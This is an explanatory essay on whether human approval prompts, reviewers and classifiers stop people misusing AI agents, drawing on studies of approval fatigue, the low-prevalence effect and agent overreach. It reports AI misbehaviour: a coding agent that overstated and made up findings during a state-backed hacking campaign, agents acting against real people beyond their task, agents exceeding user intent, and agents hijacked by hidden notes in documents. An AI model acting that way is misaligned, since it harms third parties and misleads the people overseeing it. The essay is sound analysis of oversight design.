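# Do human checkpoints stop people from misusing AI?

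## What a human checkpoint is and what it would have to do

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to do harm that they intend or knowingly accept. Companies that offer AI systems to the public forbid some uses, including fraud, sexual images of real people without their consent, breaking into computer networks, and help with biological or chemical weapons, but some people try anyway. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides risks into misuse, malfunctions, in which a system fails or behaves unexpectedly, and systemic risks, which arise from the technology's spread through society and the economy.

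The first defence against misuse is refusal, in which the model itself declines to carry out a request. Developers produce refusals mostly through training. Clifford's *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the GPT-4 era, explains that they take an existing model and train it further on examples of how to answer irresponsible requests. Developers can also run classifiers alongside the model. These are automated systems that label text, images or actions as allowed or suspect.

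Neither defence is reliable. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2025 that its staff had found ways to override the safeguards in every system they tested, across a range of harmful requests, although this was taking more expert time for some models. Later results vary more between models. When the research organisation FAR.AI ran identical tests on four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), testers broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each but did not break those of the other two. So a person who wants harmful help can sometimes get it, and their chances depend a good deal on whose model they use. Dario Amodei, who runs the developer Anthropic, thinks the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, but he grants in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that nobody can reduce them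 to exactly zero.

A failed refusal matters more when the model is running an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or email. If a chatbot fails to refuse a fraudster, it writes a message that the fraudster must still send, whereas an agent can send the message, read the replies and answer them. Agents are also often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same underlying models used as chatbots, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

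The usual response to imperfect safeguards is to add more, so that if one fails another can still work. Engineers call this defence in depth, and it works best when the layers fail independently. A human is an obvious candidate for an extra layer.

### Who decides

A human checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a person can stop the work. The term is broader than "human in the loop", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines in its glossary as people reviewing and approving a system's actions before it executes them. For example, a bank clerk who questions a strange payment may prevent a fraud without reviewing any AI system's actions.

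Suppose a man wants to use an AI agent to write and send fake invoices to small firms. Several steps in his scheme could depend on a human decision, and who makes that decision matters most.

The person who decides may be the user. Many agents show approval prompts, messages in which they ask the user to allow or reject a planned action. The fraudster's agent, for example, might ask him whether to send forty emails. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) observe that these prompts blur the line between a system's user and its overseer. They also warn of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many routine prompts. But the fraudster would approve the emails even if he read the prompt carefully, because he wants them sent.

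A company reviewer, whose job is to examine flagged activity by other people, may decide instead. A classifier or an employee first flags a conversation, account or order, marking it for the reviewer to examine. How well this works depends partly on precision, the share of flagged cases that are real violations. The reviewer may be able to warn, restrict or ban the user, and some companies also make referrals, which are reports of users to the police.

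The scheme also needs the cooperation of people and businesses outside the AI company. The invoices are worthless unless a bookkeeper pays them and a bank accepts the money. A biological attack is a more serious case. It needs materials as well as instructions, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes controls on reagents, the substances a laboratory works with, among the layers of defence outside the model.

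The last kind of human checkpoint is the would-be offender, who sees a message meant to make him think again. A deterrence warning is shown to someone seeking something illegal, and it states that the thing is illegal, that it has consequences, or where to get help. A reconsideration prompt pauses an action so that the person can think again, but leaves him free to continue. The same person may also see approval prompts, but those are for checking whether the agent's plan matches what he wants, while warnings and reconsideration prompts concern whether he should want it.

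### Which users a checkpoint could affect

People who misuse AI differ in their state of mind, so a checkpoint that works on one may be useless against another. Criminologists have long seen similar differences among offenders. In *A Reply to Wortley's Critique of Situational Crime Prevention*, Cornish and Clarke recall an old division of offenders into committed, part-time and opportunistic. Their committed offender, an "ideal type" rather than a real person, has settled any moral doubts before reaching the scene. From then on he attends to risk, effort and reward, and he is experienced enough not to let second thoughts disrupt the crime.

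A similar division suits users of AI:

- Careless users want something ordinary, see that their way of getting it may hurt somebody, and go on without giving it much thought. A landlord who has an agent compile private details about his tenants might be one.
- Tempted users know that the thing is wrong and have not made up their minds. They might drop it if it became awkward, slow or frightening.
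- Determined users have decided, and will spend time or money to get round an obstacle.

The table shows how each checkpoint could plausibly affect each kind of user. It is based on reasoning about motives and contains no measurements.

| Who decides | Careless user | Tempted user | Determined user |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, at an approval prompt | May notice the harm if the prompt makes it plain | May hesitate, or click through | Approves what they asked for |
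| A company reviewer | Can intervene before a habit forms | Can intervene, and the thought of being read may put them off | Can close the account if a flag comes in time |
| Another person or business | Can ask a question that the user had not asked | Adds delay and the risk of exposure | Can block the act if the user has no other source |
| The would-be offender, after a warning or a request to reconsider | May learn that the act is harmful or illegal | May stop while still undecided | Has already considered it |

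The boundaries are not sharp, and an outsider can easily misjudge them. Cornish and Clarke point out that a crime that looks like a sudden impulse often follows earlier decisions that the observer never saw. Someone who types a harmful request may have been working up to it for months, so we can't assume that most misusers are wavering just because their requests look casual.

Only two rows of the table offer much hope of stopping determined users, and in both, someone other than the user makes the decision. There is a good theoretical reason for this. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions that a person supervising an AI system must meet to reduce risk. The person needs causal power, meaning an available action that would make a difference; epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk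 and how to avert it; self-control, which includes the ability to keep paying attention; and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to avert the risk. The first three are enough to make a person morally responsible for the outcome, even without fitting intentions.

If the invoice fraudster is the overseer, he can cancel the emails, knows what they are for, and is in control of himself. He is therefore fully responsible for the fraud, but useless as a safeguard against it. A better interface will not fix this. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which is mostly about making the overseer's job more meaningful and satisfying, acknowledges that designers may be unable to stop people with bad intentions from overseeing badly. An approval prompt is also a poor layer in a defence in depth against a determined misuser, because it depends on the good faith of the person it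 is meant to restrain.

### The chain of four factors

Suppose that the right person holds the checkpoint. Several things must still go well, one after another, before it prevents any harm. A simple product expresses this:

**Harm prevented = r × d × a × (1 − s)**

Here r is the share of harmful workflows that reach the checkpoint. For a workflow that reaches it, d is the chance that the person there recognises the harm. Once the person has recognised it, a is the chance that they act effectively. Of the users they stop, s is the share who succeed by another route. The result is the share of all harmful workflows that end without the harm.

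Reach (r) is zero when somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own hardware, however good the reviewers are, because a company reviewer sees none of that use. Clifford notes that once developers release a model for download, there is no reliable way to oversee its use. Reach can also be low inside a company's own service if the classifier fails to flag conversations that it should.

Recognition (d) depends on what the person can see. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that people "in the loop" have different information depending on whether they approve a plan, watch the work as it runs or inspect the finished product. Someone who approves only the outline of a plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. Misuse is harder to catch than a mistake because the details may all be correct. For example, an email asking a firm to pay a false invoice may have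 nothing else wrong with it. If the person sees only what a model did not refuse, the most obvious misuse has already been removed, and a larger share of what remains will look innocent.

Effective action (a) requires the authority, time and will to stop the work. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that is not connected to anything. A reviewer who is allowed to write a note but not to suspend an account is in much the same position. Human decisions are also slow compared with an agent's, so a reviewer may make the correct decision days after the agent has sent emails that cannot be recalled.

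The last factor covers displacement, which happens when a person who is blocked continues by another route, such as a new account, another model or another supplier. Displacement is probably less common when a checkpoint changes people's minds than when it only blocks them, since a person who has given up the idea has no reason to look for another route.

The arithmetic is easiest to follow with numbers. These are invented. Let r be 0.5, d 0.6, a 0.8 and s 0.5. Then:

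0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.12

Suppose that 50 out of 100 harmful workflows reach the checkpoint. The reviewer recognises 30 of them and effectively stops 24. Half of the users behind those 24 find another way, which leaves 12 cases of harm prevented. None of the individual figures looks especially bad, and a company could truthfully announce that its reviewers stop 80 per cent of the harmful workflows they recognise, even though 88 of the original 100 still lead to harm.

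Because the factors multiply, the product can never be larger than the smallest of them, so money spent on improving a strong factor is largely wasted while another is near zero. If the person at the checkpoint almost never recognises the harm, so that d is 0.02, and the other factors stay the same, the result falls to 0.004, or 4 cases in 1,000. Sending every harmful workflow through the checkpoint doubles r and raises the result to 8 in 1,000. If the person also acts on every harm they recognise, it rises to 10 in 1,000. Displacement can limit the result in the same way. If 95 per cent of stopped users succeed elsewhere, a checkpoint with perfect reach, recognition and action prevents only 5 cases in 100.

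The formula counts cases rather than damage, so preventing a prank counts as much as preventing a poisoning. It omits people who never attempt misuse because they know somebody may be watching, and honest users whom a checkpoint delays by mistake. It is also easy to make the mistake of measuring each factor on a different group of people and multiplying the results. Careless users may go through a checkpoint and accept its decision, while determined ones may avoid it or try again another way. An average over both groups can look good even if the checkpoint stops hardly any of the people who would do the most harm, so the formula has to be calculated separately for each kind of user.

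### Misuse and the agent's own mistakes

Agents also do harm that nobody asked for when they overreach, meaning they go beyond what their user asked them to do. Serious examples occurred in 2026. The AI Security Institute reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that agents in one of its own cybersecurity tests took sustained action against real people, which was outside their task and against the intentions of the staff running them.

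Overreach and misuse may cause the same damage, but the user's role in each is different. When an agent overreaches, a user who is shown what it is about to do has every reason to refuse. In misuse, the agent is following instructions and the user is the source of the danger. The same approval prompt can therefore be a sensible protection against overreach without protecting against misuse at all.

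Research on human oversight has mostly studied mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues argue for oversight because agents can take incorrect actions with damaging or irreversible results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer for their users, examines how people locate and define errors. The older evidence that Sterz and colleagues review also concerns mistakes, particularly those due to automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it.

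Part of the explanation is that people originally wanted oversight to catch unreliable machines. Another part is probably practical. An experimenter can plant an error in an agent's work, recruit ordinary volunteers who want the task to go well, and count how many notice the error. Fraud is harder to study this way because it would be unethical to recruit volunteers to commit it, volunteers who only pretend to commit it have nothing to gain or lose, and real fraudsters don't volunteer for such studies.

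Studies of error are still useful for estimating d, within limits. If attentive, well-meaning people miss an obvious mistake on their screen, a tired reviewer may well miss a disguised crime. The studies are much less useful for a, because their participants wanted to stop what they found. They are no use for s, because they involve an agent's mistakes rather than a person who might open a new account and try again after being caught.

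## Approval prompts in AI agents

An AI agent works in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The software around the model, called a harness, carries out the action and returns the result, and then the model proposes the next one. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a session may go through hundreds of these rounds.

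The harness compares each of the agent's actions with its rules, allows some, blocks others, and shows the user an approval prompt for the rest. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had told to replace one word in a file outside the project folder. The prompt displayed a dense string of code that would check whether the file existed, replace the word and search for the result. One option was to approve the command and not be asked again about that kind of command.

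When an agent asks for approval, the user can allow the action, reject it, or set a rule that stops the agent from asking again. OpenAI lets Codex users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. The two options look alike on the screen, but the rule is a much bigger decision because it covers future actions that nobody has seen yet, whereas a single approval covers an action the user has had a chance to read about. Every rule lowers r, the share of harmful workflows that reach the checkpoint.

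Reading the prompt may not help much either. Most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), and the user has to work out what the command will change. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains. Approving one step at a time can also fail because a step that is acceptable by itself can complete a series of steps that the user has forbidden, according to *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026).

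Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Uninformative approval prompts contributed to 31 of them, and automatic approval, where users had switched the prompts off, contributed to 80. They left out cases where the user had asked for the destructive action, so the counts cover unwanted behaviour by agents and exclude misuse.

### When the approver is the offender

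Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which the people approving the AI agent's actions were the attackers themselves. In September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded with high confidence that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to try to break into about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers got into a handful of them.

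Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work in the hacking campaigns. Anthropic estimates that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical decision points in each campaign. The table shows how the work was divided, with times from two examples Anthropic gives.

| Stage | Claude's part | The operators' part |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Very little | Chose the organisation |
| Breaking in | Looked for a weakness, prepared the attack and carried it out once approved (1 to 4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack (2 to 10 minutes) |
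| Moving further inside | Collected stolen passwords and tried them out | Reviewed the passwords and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Extracted the data and sorted it by value (2 to 6 hours) | Reviewed the results and approved what to take (5 to 20 minutes) |

The human checkpoints in this workflow were in places a safety engineer might well have chosen, but the operators, like the invoice fraudster, did not want to prevent the harm. This made *a* in the formula zero, however high reach and recognition were.

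The approvals helped the attackers manage the work. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. For example, it claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented publicly available information as a major discovery. The operators had to check its results before relying on them. Approval also let them keep control of decisions that a spy agency would presumably not want to leave to a machine, such as when to move from looking at a target to attacking it. A clearer prompt, which helps an honest user catch an agent's mistakes, could therefore also help an attacker catch mistakes that would have spoiled the attack.

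The attackers had built these decision points into their own framework around Claude Code, so they chose where to put them. Claude Code's own permission prompts would not have constrained them more, since a user can approve each prompt or, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains, turn them all off. Closer human involvement would not have helped the victims either, because the people involved were the attackers. In a set of intrusions that Anthropic had identified in June 2025, people directed the work much more closely and used that control to carry out the intrusions.

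Anthropic's investigators, who were not part of the attackers' group, disrupted the 2025 campaign. Over ten days they banned accounts as they identified them, and they notified the affected organisations and the authorities. But a banned group can still try another company's model.

An approval prompt is more likely to stop careless users, such as the landlord collecting details about his tenants. If he read in a prompt that the agent was about to copy eleven people's bank statements to a shared folder, he might realise for the first time what he was doing. He would not learn this from a prompt that showed only the name of a script. It is hard to say how often a plain description would stop such a person, because the main experiments on approval have tested actions that the user never asked for.

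It could also help if the approver is independent of the user. Suppose an employee tells the firm's agent to send a client list to a private address, intending to sell it, but a colleague has to approve anything that leaves the company. The colleague gains nothing from the theft and has good reason to refuse. Some workplaces already have a second person in a similar position. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, half of whom said they required additional human review for high-risk changes. Those reviews exist mainly to protect the software, but the same arrangement could catch a dishonest employee if the colleague notices the misuse.

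### How often people notice a dangerous command

The best measurements of whether people notice what an agent is doing come from research on actions the user did not want. This research is relevant to misuse only for what it shows about human attention.

The largest study appears in Anthropic's August 2026 announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

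The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the classifier in auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automated check. The classifier blocked 937, or 89 per cent.

Anthropic adds that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier had allowed. By subtraction, the classifier also blocked the other 137 of the 143 commands that people blocked, and both missed 110.

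| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The human alone catches 143 and the classifier alone catches 937, or 89.0 per cent. Together they catch 943, or 89.6 per cent, so adding the human to the classifier catches six more.

The testers caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands overall, but only 6 of the 116 that the classifier allowed. If the two layers had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people also found it harder to recognise the commands that the classifier missed. A second layer that shares the first one's blind spots adds less protection than its own catch rate implies. This calculation also assumes that the testers would have behaved the same way if a classifier had screened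 the commands first, and they might have been even less careful.

The testers rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it may not be the whole explanation. Someone who clicks "yes" without reading will get through 50 prompts sooner than someone who reads each one, so the later figure may include more people who were careless from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, which would help to separate the two explanations.

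The 13.6 per cent rate probably does not apply to people in general, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command. People can be much more careful when they have something at stake. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier experiment in which people carried out a banking task while seeing increasingly alarming signs of danger. Two thirds of those playing a role ignored every sign, compared with one third of those using their own passwords. Developers protecting their own work would probably also do better than Anthropic's testers.

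Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It published the study in a post announcing that most new sessions would use the classifier by default, and it chose the test and the commands. Its engineers were more cautious in their earlier account of building auto mode. They reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and they wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who manually approves every action carefully. The August study doesn't contradict this, because it measured what testers did rather than what a careful person could do. In August, Anthropic still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

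An academic study, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), also found that people rarely noticed problems. Its 303 participants did realistic jobs, such as picking the best candidate for a post, with the help of an agent that the researchers had set up to work against them. In one scenario, a hidden note in a document could bias the agent's advice. Only 8.6 per cent of participants noticed the attack, although 75.3 per cent felt confident that they could spot risks from AI. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, apparently because they trusted the agent's procedure and paid less attention to the content. The task was harder than Anthropic's, since the agent was misleading people and no prompt displayed a plainly dangerous command. Li and colleagues think that people who delegate a job shift from asking whether something is safe to asking whether it is done.

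The colleague who must approve the dishonest employee's email should do better than the testers if they have a clear duty to look for theft, because the testers had no idea what the study was about. The colleague could also do worse, because the testers missed clearly dangerous commands and a thief would try to make the email look ordinary. If the colleague recognised only 13.6 per cent of harmful requests, the checkpoint could prevent at most about 14 harms in 100, even if every request reached it, the colleague stopped every theft they recognised and no thief found another route.

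### What users do in everyday work

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August announcement. The company's earlier engineering post gave 93 per cent.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are inattentive. If 99 per cent of commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 99 per cent of them. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so the same population can say no. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer to do the job differently, rather than because they have spotted a danger. A plan in ordinary language is also easier to disagree with than a line of code.

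The rules users write are stronger evidence that they want the questions to stop. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule allowing some shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43 per cent allowed programs that can run arbitrary code, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two per cent had at some time used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

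Because of these habits, fewer commands reach a person for review, so someone who could recognise a dangerous command may never see it. Some of the rules may not reflect a considered choice. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, and that products should avoid treating it as a stable preference.

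Wu and colleagues surveyed developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, including reading secret files, running destructive commands and connecting to outside services. Sixty-four per cent said that they often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code that their agents wrote were not significantly less likely to say this than the others (61 per cent compared with 67 per cent).

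Developers who knew about the dangers of agents did not report being more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had heard of none. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might affect both how many incidents they hear about and how closely they review prompts. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. The survey relies on self-reports from volunteers who do not represent all developers, but it gives little support to the idea that briefing developers about past incidents would make them review actions more carefully.

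Some users seem to have shifted their attention away from approval prompts. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports on an analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users let the agent work without step-by-step approval more often but also interrupted it more often. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that they aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. The developers set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, watched it work and inspected the results. This approach is reasonable when mistakes can be undone, but it works less well for an email containing stolen data, because the email has already been sent by the time anyone inspects the result.

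Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as the kind of work they did. More importantly, the comparison leaves out harm that users explicitly requested, so a fraud carried out on a misuser's instructions would not count in either percentage.

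### Why attention fades

Psychologists have studied two effects that could make people worse at deciding which actions to approve. One is habituation, in which people respond less to something that appears repeatedly without consequence. Habituation shows up in brain scans as well as in behaviour. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) studied how the brain's response to security warnings weakens as the warnings repeat.

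In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested how much attention people still pay to a dialog box after seeing it repeatedly. They asked people to answer the same box as many times as possible in five minutes. Each box contained a line of text that made no difference to the answer, and at first only the "yes" button worked. Without warning, the line changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. Across all versions of the experiment, 872 people completed it. Among those who saw a standard box, only 14 per cent pressed "no" the first time the new instruction appeared. In another group, which saw the standard box just 22 times before the change, 13 per cent responded at once, so most of the loss of attention apparently occurred within 22 repetitions.

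The researchers set out to create extreme habituation and told people to work fast on a task with no security risk. No group saw the new instruction without being habituated first, so the experiment doesn't establish how many people would have missed it anyway. It does show that most people actively answering a prompt can fail to react when its text changes, even when the change is to their advantage.

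The other effect is that people are more likely to miss something they are searching for when it seldom appears. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005 with a visual search task. People missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the effect even in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and it describes the problem as stubborn.

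Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets, and the cause affects what an approval system could do about it. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) argues that people speed up when targets are rare, and that letting them correct their answers easily prevents many of the resulting misses. But an agent may act as soon as the user clicks, which leaves no time for a correction. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people and attributed the misses mainly to attention drifting away from the task. A chance to correct the answer would help less if the user's attention had drifted.

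Both effects probably contributed to the results of Anthropic's study. Its prompts came one after another in a familiar form, and a dangerous command that followed 50 harmless ones made up only about 2 per cent of the prompts. But rarity alone is unlikely to explain a miss rate of 86 per cent, because people in Wolfe's experiment missed only 30 per cent of even rarer targets. Wolfe's participants knew what to look for, whereas nobody had told the testers in Anthropic's study to look for anything.

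If the rarity of dangerous requests does weaken approval, safer agents will make their human approvers less reliable. Users who seldom see a dangerous request learn not to expect one, whether the agent rarely proposes them or a good classifier screens them out first. This problem would be severe for an independent approver looking for misuse, because most employees are honest and the approver might see thousands of legitimate requests for each theft.

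### Replacing the user's approval

Developers have begun to take these decisions away from users. In April 2026 OpenAI announced a Codex mode in which a separate agent, rather than the user, reviews actions that cross the boundary of its protected workspace (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In October, after its August change to Claude Code, Anthropic announced that it planned to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Other researchers are trying to keep the user involved through redesigned prompts or standing rules written in plain language. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tests such rules.

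Automatic approval of this kind makes little difference to a determined misuser. Anthropic's engineers do not include a user who wants the harm among their four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, somebody has planted instructions in the material it reads, or it is pursuing a goal of its own. The classifier uses the user's messages to decide what the user has authorised. The engineers also tried a version that was given only the agent's actions. It let the fewest dangerous actions through, but they did not adopt it because it blocked things users had plainly asked for.

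Anthropic's auto mode classifier checks whether the user has authorised an action, which is sensible for a tool meant to protect users from their agents. But a fraudster who clearly asks for forty false invoices has given that authorisation, so other safeguards, such as the model's refusals, would have to stop him. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, including sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, but the user can still leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

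The change may remove a useful check on careless users. The landlord with the tenants' bank statements would no longer see a prompt before each step, and if the classifier labelled the copying as authorised, nothing would interrupt him.

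## Designing approvals and reviews that people can carry out

One way to deal with inattentive users is to hand approvals to a classifier. Another is to help people decide better by changing what they see, how often they see it, or who does the approving. Researchers have tested several of these changes, but nearly always on overreach or attacks that the approver did not want. The results therefore mainly concern recognition (d), and they matter most for an independent approver, such as the colleague who checks what leaves the company.

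### Rules that users write in advance

One way to spare people hundreds of prompts is to let them decide once. Ting Yan tested this in August 2026 for *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, which included sorting out email and getting to the airport. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, posting publicly that the user was travelling, and reading private messages. Everybody saw the same plain-language descriptions, but the permission system differed between three groups:

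- With approval of each action, people allowed or denied all 18.
- With automated review, a model allowed 8 actions and sent the other 10 to the participant. Those 10 included all the overreach, so a person still made every decision that mattered.
- With standing rules, people first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

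| | Approval of each action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Share of prompts that showed overreach | 39% | 70% | 52% |
| Overreach approved when a prompt showed it | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| All overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Total time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

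After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action did (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than automated review did (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first gap remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the standing-rules group after randomization, which could have distorted the result, but both gaps were slightly larger among the original participants.

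The rules did badly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Of the 140 rules that people wrote, 114 were "ask" rules, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The "ask" rules led to prompts for 199 of the group's 245 overreach actions, and people explicitly approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through another 15, for a total of 148. For private information, 23 of 35 people chose "ask". A "never" rule there would have blocked nothing the task required, although people could not have known that when they wrote the rule.

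This explains how the overreach got through, but not why people with standing rules were so much readier to approve it. Selection could explain part of the difference, since anyone who wrote "never" had already removed the prompts they were most likely to refuse. But it can't explain all of it, because even if we count all those automatic blocks as refusals, people with standing rules still let through 60 per cent of the overreach, compared with 40 per cent among people asked to approve each action. Perhaps people who had told the assistant to ask felt they had already been careful, though the experiment was not designed to test that.

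Yan suggests that software could look for patterns in a user's answers and propose a narrower rule, such as always allowing messages to one recipient. The study did not test this. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue. If they are right, the software could turn a lapse of attention into a permanent permission. They also point out that "deny" is ambiguous. A user who stops an agent from reading a password file may be forbidding only that file, or anything that needs the password. An agent that assumes the narrower meaning can look for another way to get access.

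### Why approval of each action did better than expected

People who approved each action in Yan's study blocked about 60 per cent of the overreach, whereas Anthropic's 1,053 testers rejected 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw. The two studies differ in several ways, so any explanation for the gap is a hypothesis.

One possible explanation is how common the bad actions were. In Yan's study, 7 of 18 actions were bad, while Anthropic's had only one in a long session. The research on rare targets suggests that someone who sees a bad request every two or three prompts will keep looking for more.

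However, Yan's own figures give this idea little support. With automated review, 70 per cent of the prompts showed overreach, and people refused a slightly smaller proportion of it than when 39 per cent did. Frequency may matter only when bad requests are very rare. Anthropic's testers also did poorly from the start, before the session could have taught them that danger was unusual. They may have brought that expectation from ordinary work.

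Differences in wording and task may also have mattered. Yan's participants read sentences such as "read recent bank transactions", while the testers read commands. The participants only had to supervise the assistant, while the testers had coding to do and no instruction to watch for danger. A result from an online game suggests that looking for danger helps even when the text is technical. Scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports that players missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays, though people who choose to play a game about spotting threats are not typical approvers. Settling the matter would require an experiment that shows people the same commands and varies only the share that are dangerous.

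Until somebody does, it would be optimistic to expect a colleague who rarely meets a theft to catch 60 per cent of them.

The usual advice is to ask less often and save prompts for more important decisions. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting limits within which the agent needs no approval, and letting it finish a unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. In Yan's results, both alternatives cut the number of prompts by roughly 40 per cent, but neither blocked more overreach. But the session lasted only minutes, so it could not show how fewer prompts would affect someone who answers them all week.

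### Showing what an action will do

Some approval prompts leave out the information a user needs to spot a problem. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A malicious note in one document leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv, and the agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't see what is wrong without knowing how the agent made the file.

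This example comes from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a November 2026 study in which Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each screen. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each screen in the table gave more help than the one above it. The last two showed the same facts, but the final screen combined them into one statement of the consequence, for example, that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would now go to the auditor.

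| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

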